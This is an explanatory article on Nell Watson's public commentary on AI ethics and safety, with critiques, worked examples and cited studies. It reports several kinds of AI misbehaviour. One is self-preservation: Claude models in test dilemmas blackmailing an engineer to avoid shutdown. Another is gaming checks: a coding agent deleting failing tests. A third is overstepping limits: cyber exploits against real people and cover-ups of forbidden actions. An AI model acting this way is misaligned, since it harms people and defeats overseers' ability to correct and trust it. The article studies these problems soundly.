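# Nell Watson's talks, interviews and press comment on AI ethics

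## 2014 to 2022: lectures on teaching machines human values

Eleanor "Nell" Watson, an engineer and writer from Northern Ireland, has spoken publicly on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least August 2014. Up to 2022 her main theme was value alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match human values and preferences. This is difficult because engineers have to give a machine a goal or a set of examples, and neither captures everything people care about.

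Watson came to AI ethics from machine vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2011 she founded Poikos, now QuantaCorp, whose software takes body measurements from two photographs. *Machine Ethics*, her 2017 fellowship biography, lists her as associate faculty at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, where she went on to teach AI and ethics. She has also held posts at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. *Nell Watson*, a profile from the speakers' agency Speaker Ideas, names her as chair of an IEEE expert group on transparency and vice-chair of its P7001 transparency standard.

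A fault in the Poikos product led Watson to machine learning, she told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in 2024. The software had to separate customers from the background before it could measure them. Her team wrote rules for this by hand, but rules that worked for the head failed at the crotch, and when one arm came out right, the other did not. Around 2011 or 2012 they turned to deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to match examples. They used photo-editing software to cut people out of several hundred pictures, then trained the program on the results. After an hour or two of processing, she said, the system worked "flawlessly every single time".

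"Flawlessly" is how Watson, as founder, remembered her own product more than ten years later, but her general point was right, and machine vision as a field made the same switch in those years. She later proposed a similar approach to ethics, which was to collect examples of good behaviour where nobody can write down the rules for it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two people with editing software will draw nearly the same outline around a body but may well disagree about how a machine should behave.

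### The 2014 talk and its headlines

On 20 August 2014 Watson spoke for just under 17 minutes at The Conference, an annual event on technology and human behaviour in Malmö, Sweden. Gizmodo Australia gives the title as "Helping Computers to Understand Humans", but the organisers list the video as *Machines will replace humans at every level* (2014). Most of the talk was about what machines could do. Watson said that children learn abilities by recognising patterns and that machines were starting to do the same, at about the level of a bee. Saul (2014), in *Robots must learn to value humans* for The Independent, described this as a move from rule-following to the quick, intuitive judgement that psychologists call "system one". Watson expected robots to take over stockbroking, law and medical analysis. Jobs with an emotional side, such as nursing, were "safe for now, but not forever", according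 to SlashGear's *Futurist Warns Robots May One Day Kill Us All*.

Watson ended with the argument that made her name, that kindness would not be enough even if a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, turned out to be friendly. She reworked Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic, saying that "any sufficiently benevolent action is indistinguishable from malevolence." Out of pure compassion, such a system could conclude that "the kindest and best thing for humanity is to end us". She argued that machines therefore have to be able to understand human values.

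The reworked Clarke line conflates two claims. The first is that a kind act can look cruel to someone who does not know the reason for it, as a vaccination does to a dog. The second is that an act with a kind motive can in fact be terrible. Only the second claim leads to Watson's conclusion, and a small calculation shows how that could happen.

Suppose that engineers tell a system only to minimise total suffering among the people alive,

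S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

where each person's suffering s is zero or more. Three people suffer 2, 5 and 1, so S = 8. A treatment that brings the 5 down to 3 gives S = 6. Painlessly killing all three leaves nothing to add up, so S = 0, and no medicine or policy can score lower than that. The system needs no malice to choose it. AI researchers call this specification gaming: satisfying the letter of a stated goal by a shortcut that defeats its purpose.

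Having the system maximise happiness minus suffering would fix this only in some cases. If the three people have happiness of 6, 4 and 7, the total is 17 − 8 = 9, which is higher than the empty world's zero, so they live. But if their happiness is 1, 2 and 1, the total is 4 − 8 = −4, and the empty world scores higher again. Neither formula accounts for people's wish to go on living or their right to decide the matter themselves. Moral philosophers make the same objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only the reduction of suffering counts.

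The example supports Watson's claim that a single kind goal is not enough. Her remedy is less convincing, because a machine could understand human values perfectly well and still pursue something else.

The press reported mainly on the last minute of the talk. In Gizmodo Australia's longer quotation, Watson uses both "perhaps" and "may be" when she calls teaching machines human values the most important work of our lifetimes. Saul's version omits both hedges. Saul also quotes her warning about machines "killing us out of kindness", so The Independent's headline stayed close to her words. The unsigned blog story *Robots could murder us out of KINDNESS* (2014) strayed from them and opens with extermination by "Terminator-style robots".

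Watson replied on her own site in *Comments on 'Robots could murder us out of kindness'*. She said that she had never spoken of robot murder as such, only of a benevolent system that could plausibly find it ethical to end civilisation. A few weeks earlier, she explained, she had attended the Effective Altruism Summit in Berkeley, a meeting of people who try to work out how to do the most good, where speakers discussed AI as a threat to human survival. Inspired by the summit, she added the passage as a short closing section to a talk about something else. She wrote that many experts were far more eminent and that she was "simply a curious enthusiast".

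In the same post, Watson wrote that the world had perhaps 40 serious AI researchers, with half a dozen committed to making AI friendly. Thousands of people worked on AI in 2014, so the figure of 40 makes sense only if she meant researchers trying to build a general, human-level intelligence.

### EthicsNet and the Saturday morning cartoon

Over the next five years Watson worked on how machines might acquire values. By 2017 she had co-founded OpenEth, a project to gather ethical rules of thumb from the public for use in autonomous systems. That June she told an education conference that AI needs good role models, and that non-fiction is for facts while fiction is for values. The wording comes from a listener's notes, *#OEB_midsummit Humanising machine learning by @nellwatson* (Inge, 2017). Inge was not fully persuaded, and asked in the margin why a child would want a machine to say how a drawing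 could be better.

Watson came to regularly compare teaching AI to raising a child. On 6 April 2018 she lectured at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad on "Artificial Intelligence and Educating for Tomorrow". She said that AI is growing up like a young child and "it's up to us to teach it and raise it right". UWI St. Augustine (2018) reports that she spent the second half of the lecture on human children, and said schools should produce "chefs not cooks", people who can do more than follow a recipe.

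She also told the Trinidad audience that machines could now replicate anything the human brain does in a second or less. A few months later, her next project, the non-profit EthicsNet, described machine ethics as a field with few or no deployable engineering solutions. That counts against her claim, because people can tell at a glance that somebody is being rude.

EthicsNet planned to build a collection of examples of good behaviour for machines to learn from. It was modelled on ImageNet, the large set of labelled pictures from Fei-Fei Li and her team that had given machine vision both training material and a common test. *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, HeroX's page for a public competition in 2018, sets the modest standard that machines should behave about as well as a "well-raised young human child or friendly dog". EthicsNet offered up to $10,000 in prizes for ideas on designing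 the dataset. The page counts 176 teams, almost 20 of which had sent in an entry by three days before the deadline.

First prize went to G Gordon Worley, who thought that an ordinary dataset would not work. In *A developmentally situated approach to teaching normative behavior to AI*, he argued that children and animals learn norms by doing things and being corrected, and that the right correction depends on how much the learner can grasp. Adults tell a small child never to hit anyone, for example, and leave self-defence for later. He proposed that people should correct an AI assistant while it helped them with some other task. This would be slow and need the cooperation of large AI companies, and people of different cultures would teach contradictory lessons, a problem he left open. AI companies later made something close to this standard practice, using people's ratings of a chatbot's answers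 to steer its training.

Watson kept to the idea of a dataset in an undated essay, *Humanising Machines*. She called good manners "the mother of morality" and proposed to start with what one might teach a six-year-old: don't stare, keep quiet in a church or museum, tell people if they drop something important. People of many cultures and creeds would label the examples, and a "passport of values" would let a machine adapt to each user. She also warned that an extremist group that gained control of the values in everyone's machines could use them to crush dissent.

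Teaching a machine to keep quiet in museums and hand back dropped wallets is a sensible place to start, but it may teach the machine nothing about whether to end all suffering, the problem she had raised in Malmö.

In 2019 she spoke at GOTO Amsterdam, a conference for software developers. The abstract of her talk, *Machine Ethics* (2019), states the aim of making ethical decisions "computable" while respecting differences of opinion and creed. A full interview from the same visit is available as GOTO's *Machine Ethics, Artificial Intelligence & Humanity with Nell Watson & Priyanka Vergadia* (2021). In it, Watson said modern AI is a little like "a genie in your pocket" because the user shows it what to achieve and it works out how. She said people pick up morality from things as simple as Saturday morning cartoons rather than from lessons at school, by seeing who the goodies and baddies are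 and inferring what makes them so. She thought machines would need similar examples.

### Whether machines can learn virtue from stories

Researchers had already tried the idea on a small scale with Quixote, a system that learned acceptable behaviour from simple stories. But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots? Try reading them a story*, it worked best on tasks very similar to those in the stories. Real fiction was harder to learn from because its language is subtle and its heroes sometimes do right by breaking the rules.

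Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a much stronger test in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why earlier Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. They concluded that a model tends to treat such a scene as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as AIs usually do in the text it was trained on, most likely science fiction. Consistent with this, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

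The researchers then had a model write new stories in which AIs behave admirably, none written specifically to address blackmail. Training on these stories before the usual chat training reduced misbehaviour. Using a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence for the cartoon theory, including its unwelcome implication that a machine that can learn from heroes can also learn from villains. It also suggests that watching good characters win teaches a machine little. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, and the rate of bad conduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.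 Many of the stories likewise described what the character was thinking and feeling. The researchers do not know whether that detail matters or whether any story about a kind AI would have the same effect.

Their transcripts also bear on the weak point in the 2014 talk. One model identified the relevant value, writing that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and calling this an ethical grey area, but went ahead to pursue its assigned goal.

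OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported far less encouraging results. Researchers gave a model documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its training. The bad documents made it behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect mostly disappeared once the model had been trained to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents hardly mattered. The Anthropic gains did survive later training, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness, which may account for some of the difference.

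In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that work on Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow settings. He mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey was not testing stories in particular, but by then Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Watson was therefore right that stories can shift a machine's conduct, though they have not been enough to make it reliable.

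### AI as a weapon against the mind

When asked in the Amsterdam interview whether people should fear AI, Watson said her greatest fear was now that people would use it as a weapon to disturb other people's minds. She set aside "terminators running in the streets" and the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a system told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them. The paperclip maximiser resembles the fatally kind machine of 2014.

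Watson described two ways to undermine a person's sense of reality. One is to use convincing counterfeit evidence and fake news. The other is to make the systems a person depends on fail repeatedly, in ways that drive the person mad but that nobody can prove are deliberate. She thought political polarisation and the growing ties between AI, online services and payment processors made this more dangerous, and she wanted strong international rules. In *WHO IS NELL WATSON?*, she offers a lecture on the same theme, about deniable "glitches" used against political targets.

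The claim about deniable glitches is harder to assess than the one about forged evidence, which investigators can examine and whose cases they can count. A deliberate glitch would be a good weapon because it looks like an ordinary fault, but for the same reason, a victim's account would sound the same as that of someone who had a run of bad luck. Watson gave no documented case in the interview. Value alignment, as she had presented it, would offer little protection, because a machine that faithfully serves whoever runs it would help that person torment someone if they wanted to.

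The theme recurs in the podcast episode *AI Ethics and Social Reform with Nell Watson* (Future Grind, 2020). Its notes mention her TEDx talk "Gaslighting AI & Cyber Poltergeists" and list segments on existential risk, shadow banning (hiding someone's posts without telling them) and CulturalPeace.org, her attempt to draft rules for the culture wars in the style of the Geneva Conventions. Watson also spoke with the podcaster Nathalie Nahai in January 2022, but the notes for that episode, *Empathy, Participation & The Future Of AI* (Nahai, 2022), give little beyond the title and a biography.

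Watson's hour-long keynote for Singularity University, *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence*, is undated. It is probably from 2022 or 2023, since the biography beside it includes posts missing from Nahai's introduction, such as consultant to Apple on philosophical matters, but leaves out the book she published in 2024. The abstract covers transparency, bias, privacy and accountability, which she groups under AI ethics as distinct from AI safety. It also covers whether people should build something merely because they can, but does not mention superintelligence.

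## 2023: the call for a pause, AI ethics and safety, and relationships with machines

In November 2023, Watson explained the difference between AI ethics and AI safety at length in an interview of almost an hour and a half with the data scientist Jon Krohn. The full transcript accompanies Super Data Science Podcast's *A.I. Agents Will Develop Their Own Distinct Culture, with Nell Watson* (2023). ChatGPT was nearly a year old, and Watson had joined a public call for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. She was about to publish a book, *Taming the Machine*, and told Krohn she was proud that it covered both ethics and safety, because people in one field rarely talk to people in the other.

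### AI ethics and AI safety

Watson uses "AI ethics" to mean work on making present systems fair, transparent, accountable and respectful of privacy. Her examples were the British Post Office's Horizon software and the Dutch child benefit scandal, where officials trusted a computer system too much and innocent people suffered as a result. She uses "AI safety" to mean work on making systems understand and pursue what people actually want, including as the systems grow more capable.

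She illustrated the safety problem by retelling "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple wish on a cursed paw for £200, and the money arrives because their son has died in an accident at work. They wish him alive again, but he comes back as a shambling corpse, so they use the last wish to return him to his grave. Watson said AI will likewise often give people what they think they want, or take a shortcut that misses the goal altogether.

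The story covers only the first of these two failures. The paw delivers the £200 but causes harm the couple never thought to rule out. In the second failure, a shortcut leaves the real job undone. Suppose a company rewards a coding program for the share of tests its software passes. Seven out of ten pass, so the score is 7/10 = 0.7. The program can repair the three faults and score 10/10 = 1, or delete the three failing tests and score 7/7 = 1. Both earn the same reward, and deleting the tests is easier. Watson said that such specification gaming had once been an academic worry but that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little step-by-step direction, were now doing it in practice.

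Watson thinks the AI ethics and AI safety camps both have a point in their quarrel. As she described it, people in AI ethics tell the safety camp to stop dwelling on the future while machines are hurting real people today. Safety people reply, in her caricature, that they are trying to save the world and have no time for a racist algorithm.

Watson's own work has involved both ethics and safety. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, interviewed her for *AI, big tech and the ethics of prediction* (2023). The article dates from late May, because it says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had appeared before a US Senate subcommittee the week before, and he testified on 16 May. Watson said she became concerned about ethics around 2014, when "horribly biased and broken systems" appeared in recruitment and criminal justice. That may well be true, but in Malmö in August 2014 she warned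 of a safety problem, a machine that could kill people out of kindness.

Krohn told her that Jeremie Harris, who advises the US and Canadian governments on AI, had observed that the same solutions often work for problems in both AI ethics and AI safety. Watson agreed, comparing the fields to two columns that meet in an arch. She said a system that understands people better makes fewer unfair mistakes, such as flagging a chat about black and white in chess as racist or discarding a CV because the word "Scunthorpe" contains an obscenity. She also said the transparency that ethicists want helps safety researchers see what a model is doing.

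These examples suit her argument because in each one the machine misinterpreted somebody. But many unfair systems work as intended. If a ministry wants to catch benefit fraud cheaply and does not mind wrongly accusing some immigrants, aligning the software more closely with the ministry's wishes will make the injustice more efficient. The victims need a court, a right of appeal, or a decision not to build the software.

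The letter Watson signed in 2023 has the opposite gap. It asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, so hiring, policing and benefits programs already in use could have carried on as before. Legislators have limited time, and working on future systems leaves them less of it for those programs. The philosopher Émile P. Torres went further in PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres blamed longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, for promoting human-level AI as humanity's saviour. In Torres's account, billionaires believed them, companies began building it, and the same people then became alarmed at the speed. If Torres is right, attention to future AI can help create the danger.

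The remedies can also conflict. Outside researchers who want to check a model for bias benefit greatly when its maker publishes it in full, but nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. In her written defence of the pause, Watson complained that Meta's LLaMA model, meant only for researchers, had leaked, and that engineers had used it to build a cheap imitation of much larger systems. Her arch comparison holds up well for tools that inspect a model, but the two camps disagree about budgets, laws and the release of models in ways that better communication would not resolve.

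### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published its open letter on 22 March 2023. *FLI open letter*, a forum post that reproduces part of the text, lists AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Watson was in the first group to sign.

In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Watson gave mostly practical reasons for a pause. She said researchers could not keep up with the field and were burning out. A break from new releases would give them and the public time to adjust, study the effects on jobs, and develop better ways of auditing systems. She argued that businesses would benefit too, since any AI project they started was liable to be obsolete before it was finished. She also feared voice cloning and the use of AI by terrorists and hate groups.

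Watson then made a far more extreme claim in the statement, writing that the present course would "assuredly drive us mad, and likely end civilization as we know it". Just before this, she cited a jump in AI performance on college physics problems, from the 39th to the 96th percentile of human results between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That jump is evidence of fast progress, but it gives little support to either prediction.

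By November she was calmer, though she told Krohn that each large increase in scale brings abilities that nobody can predict, and that a future model might act on its own goals or, with a small probability, be able to suffer. She was also struck by scaffolding, the software around a language model that lets it plan, check its work and use tools. Programs such as AutoGPT had used it to turn chatbots into agents. She now said the pause might not be "the best idea", because the whole world would not agree to it, those who ignored it could gain on those who kept to it, and raising the alarm in 2023 might amount to crying wolf, so that nobody would listen in three or five years, when the danger was greater.

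She had partly answered the first two in the spring. In her statement, she pointed out that governments have agreed treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and acid rain, and suggested that developers who broke a pause could lose access to cloud computing. She also worried about independent engineers working from their bedrooms. That worry did not apply to the letter's actual proposal, because nobody could train a successor to GPT-4 in a bedroom. A rival state or a large company could, and in those cases the argument depends on enforcement. One commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that expecting work to move elsewhere assumes that international arms control cannot work. But her precedents are easier cases. Distant instruments can record the tremor from a nuclear test, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

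Her third doubt has been partly tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described it as one of a series of similar calls to slow down. The letter came at the start of the period Watson had in mind, and the earlier alarm had clearly not stopped the people who build these systems from responding to a new one. It is harder to tell whether the earlier alarm made the public or politicians more sceptical. No binding pause was in force in early December 2026.

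### The missing ethics teams

Watson told Krohn that she finally decided to back a pause because the big technology companies, "with one or two exceptions", had let go of all their AI ethics staff. She took this as proof that the industry had no intention of regulating itself.

The cuts were real, but she exaggerated them. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics group that November. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team early in 2023 but kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, and Google still had people working on responsible AI. In the Silicon Republic interview, she said accurately that companies had been laying off their ethics staff.

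She told the same site that organisations should make ethics a dedicated department. The layoffs suggest that this would not be enough, since a company can close a department as easily as a team. Watson also supported outside rules, which are harder for a company to get rid of, though she asked for "balance and moderation".

### The beetle and the beer bottle

Watson expected the next wave of AI to be personal. A chatbot would remember that its user had a bad back on Monday and ask about it later in the week. She cited the motivational speaker Jim Rohn's maxim that people become the average of the five people closest to them. If one or two of those five are machines, she argued, the user's values will drift towards theirs, and whoever sets the machines' values gains "tremendous downstream influence on the world".

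She used the Australian jewel beetle to explain the pull of such a companion. Male beetles tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like a female but much bigger. The bottles were a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers a natural response more strongly than the real thing. In Watson's version, scientists noticed that the beetle was dying out and traced the cause to the bottles. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz did describe the mating mistake in 1983, but they came across it while watching beetles at a roadside, not while investigating a decline.

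Watson's human examples are hamburgers and pornography. She thinks a cherished relationship is stronger than either, because the people we love are the reason we go home at the end of the day. A machine could also adjust itself as it went along. Software can already estimate a person's pulse from slight changes in their face on camera, and she imagined a system that noted each sign of enjoyment and provided more of whatever had caused it.

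In May she had told Silicon Republic that AI which predicts and steers people's emotions could be "a greater threat to civilisation than rogue AI systems", extending the fear of psychological manipulation she had described in Amsterdam. She returned to the subject with the writer Gary Bolles in *Nell Watson on How AI Is Already Rewiring Us*, an episode of Singularity University's *Possible Futures Podcast* that the podcast's listing dates to 6 August 2025. According to the episode notes, Watson said that the real danger is psychological and social "rewiring", that AI will soon become a supernormal stimulus, and that AI companions may one day influence children more than people do.

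### Testing the argument

If Watson is right, chatbots should be pleasant enough to draw people away from one another. An experiment in France found roughly that, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the other half lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but they ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. Osmonbekov gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

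In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and in-person contact rose by 0.18. The drop in loneliness is small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The difference between the groups remained two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change.

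Some 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Without AI, some participants asked a friend or colleague the question they would otherwise have typed. So Watson was right that AI would interrupt how people deal with each other, but it can do so just by being handy, without any seduction. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, which may have inflated the result a little.

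Other experiments count against the idea that chatbots are already irresistible. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 new university students spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a short journal. The researchers had designed Sam as an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. Texting Sam did not change loneliness, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and texting the random student worked better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the comparison was not quite fair, since the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The same paper cites research in which a companion eased loneliness about as well as a human stranger, though a supernormal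 friend should do clearly better than a stranger.

A four-week study of 981 people came closer to varying how seductive the chatbot was. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and gave some of them a deliberately expressive voice. People with that voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those who typed. For the same amount of use, though, they were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. People who used the chatbot longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study cannot show how using one compares with having none. Another abstract of the study, on the MIT Media Lab website,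 reports no significant effects from the assigned voices and topics.

Using an assistant for five minutes a day is not much like having the companion Watson described. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took the second survey, and they were not randomly assigned. But people who see hardly anyone have less human contact for a machine to displace, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

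None of these experiments tests Watson's claim about influence, and Rohn's "average of five people" is a motivational saying, not an empirical finding. The claim is still plausible, because a single update can change the opinions of every companion a company runs, while a friend with strange opinions affects a handful of people.

### The second enlightenment

Watson also described a much happier future to Krohn. She explained it with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs, which puts food and shelter at the bottom, safety above them, and then love, esteem and self-realisation. She said industry had met the lowest two levels for most people, but civilisation could offer only self-help books and perhaps a therapist for the higher ones. AI, she said, could "industrialize the meeting of those higher needs" and so bring about a second enlightenment.

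Watson suggested that a machine might stop someone from texting an ex or sending the boss a drunken email. Since software can translate between German and Swahili, she thought it might also translate between people with different values, who often talk past each other because they use the same words differently. She hoped to move from AI "sirens", which distract people, to AI "muses", which build them up, a phrase she borrowed from her friend Dan Faggella.

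Belonging cannot be mass-produced for strangers as bread can, because to belong somewhere, a person has to matter to someone else. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. This objection applies to a machine that takes a friend's place, but not to one that helps friends settle a quarrel, because their friendship is still between people.

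A company that earns more the longer people talk to its product loses income whenever a muse gets someone to go out to dinner instead. A muse also has to steer people towards some idea of the good life, which gives its owner the influence Watson had warned about earlier in the interview. She recognised some of the danger. She praised AI counselling as nearly free and available at half past three in the morning, then said she hoped it would not be "the 5% of the time" when it went terribly wrong. She was speaking loosely, but a 5% failure rate would mean 50,000 failures among a million people in crisis.

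### Who would pay the dividend

Watson's paper *Welfare Without Taxation* proposes a way to support people whose work machines have taken over. She told Krohn that a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, is a bit like a perpetual motion machine, because there may not be enough energy in the system to run it. She suggested instead that companies run almost entirely by AI could sell goods and services. With few overheads and no need for shareholders, they could pay their profits as dividends to people who need them. She admitted that she did not know whether this was feasible, but said it seemed more so to her than "tax and spend".

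A company without shareholders still needs somebody to buy its computers, appoint its supervisor and decide who counts as needy. If private investors put up the money, they will want the profits. A government could do it, but then people would be relying on the state again, which Watson wanted to avoid. That leaves charities and member-owned mutual societies. She mentioned both, and suggested that AI could make them cheap enough to run for a single neighbourhood. A charter could oblige such a body to pay out, but charters can change. In the 1980s and 1990s the members of many British building societies voted to turn them into ordinary companies in return for cash or shares.

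Competition is a bigger problem. Suppose an AI company sells a service for £10 that costs £4 to provide. On a million sales, it has £6 million to give away. A rival with the same technology and no dividend to pay can charge £5, and once the first company matches that price, it has only £1 million left. Customers benefit from the lower price, but it doesn't give people with no income enough to live on. A lasting dividend therefore requires something rivals cannot copy. Alaska, for example, pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on revenue from state-owned oil.

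Watson's own objection to basic income also applies to the scheme. A country that paid 50 million adults £10,000 a year would need £500 billion, whether the money came from taxes or dividends. If AI makes the economy rich enough to afford that, a government could also tax the new wealth, including the profits of companies that would not share them voluntarily.

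## 2024: interviews promoting Taming the Machine

In *Taming the Machine* (Kogan Page, 2024), Watson argues that people and companies can gain a great deal from AI if they secure their systems, protect their data and learn how the technology goes wrong. The notes to London Futurists' *Taming the Machine, with Nell Watson* quote the book's introduction, which warns that those who rush in unprepared face scandals and harsh regulation, and rejects both "complacent optimism" and "defeatist pessimism". Irish Tech News, in a friendly review also titled *Taming the Machine*, praised the book's coverage but wanted more on how to use AI ethically in practice.

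Watson said more about that in interviews, especially with Jo Ann Barefoot, whose Barefoot Innovation Podcast covers financial services and their regulation. They recorded their episode, *Taming the Machine* (2024), around the end of February, 15 months after ChatGPT launched, and it came out on 9 May with a full transcript.

### False accusations

Barefoot asked Watson on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast whether AI might one day manage a person's finances. Watson thought it would, but warned that automated decisions had already ruined lives. Her main example, as in 2023, was the Post Office's Horizon software, which she said was "designed to detect fraud". She had told Krohn that it monitored workers.

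Horizon was bookkeeping software. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), its bugs sometimes produced losses in branch accounts that were "illusory rather than real". For example, if a branch starts the day with £5,000 in cash, takes in £2,000 and pays out £1,500, it should hold £5,500. If a bug records the £2,000 twice, the software calculates that the branch should hold £7,500 and reports a £2,000 shortfall, even though no money is missing.

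The Post Office made postmasters repay such shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. The inquiry found that British courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had been held responsible for losses that never happened. The inquiry also found that 59 victims had contemplated suicide and ten had attempted it, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

Watson's warning still holds despite her mistake, since officials did trust a computer over the people it implicated. However, the mistake shows that her proposed remedy is incomplete. She advised using well-understood, easily explained technology for risky decisions, with people overseeing it. Accounting software is familiar technology, and people were involved at every stage of the Horizon cases, as investigators, prosecutors and judges. But senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system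 made errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The accused needed a way to obtain the error records and challenge them in court. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing in Britain, has called for a review of the legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate.

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that Watson also cited, was simpler still, with a formula anyone could have understood. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The government then demanded repayment and left her to prove that she owed nothing.

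The Dutch child benefits scandal fits her argument about AI better, because the tax authority used software that scored claims for risk and treated claimants without Dutch nationality as riskier. Watson was right that the affair brought down the government, which resigned in January 2021. She also listed Michigan, where an unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and Denmark, without explaining what had happened there.

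Watson compared AI to jet travel in the 1950s, when some tragedies were inevitable and the industry learned from them. An airline cannot easily deny a crash, but the Post Office insisted for years that the losses were real, even though postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Watson recommended the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but a case like Horizon would enter it only after someone had established that the computer was at fault.

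### The algorithm that predicted costs

Watson told Barefoot that bias can enter a system through gaps in its data, through outdated data, or through past patterns, as when a program infers that kindergarten teachers should be women. Her most detailed example was a medical system that rated how risky a procedure would be for a patient. She said that because Black Americans as a group spend less on medical care, the system wrongly inferred that they needed less.

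The research behind this story is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's costs the next year, and health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone whose score reached the top 3% for the extra help.

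At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, because Black patients with the same number of illnesses received less care and so cost $1,801 less a year on average. If a White patient costs $10,000 a year and the programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000, a Black patient with just as many illnesses would typically cost $8,199 and miss out. The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those automatically chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

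Watson's description of the software as rating procedures is a harmless slip, but her explanation of the bias contains more important errors. As a group, Black patients cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. The gap she had in mind appears only between people who are equally ill. The software's makers had left race out of the data, and at any given score Black and White patients went on to cost roughly the same, so the machine had not "learned the wrong thing". The problem was that its makers had asked it to predict costs when the hospital wanted to know who was ill.

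This makes Watson's proposed safeguard, a set of tests that developers would run every time they updated a system, less reliable. This software would have passed any test of how well it predicted costs, for patients of either race. To find the bias, someone had to compare its scores with patients' health. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a version to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-risk patients were Black, compared with 14.1% for a version trained on costs.

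The study also shows how little human oversight can achieve. Doctors could consider each patient's records before enrolling them, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

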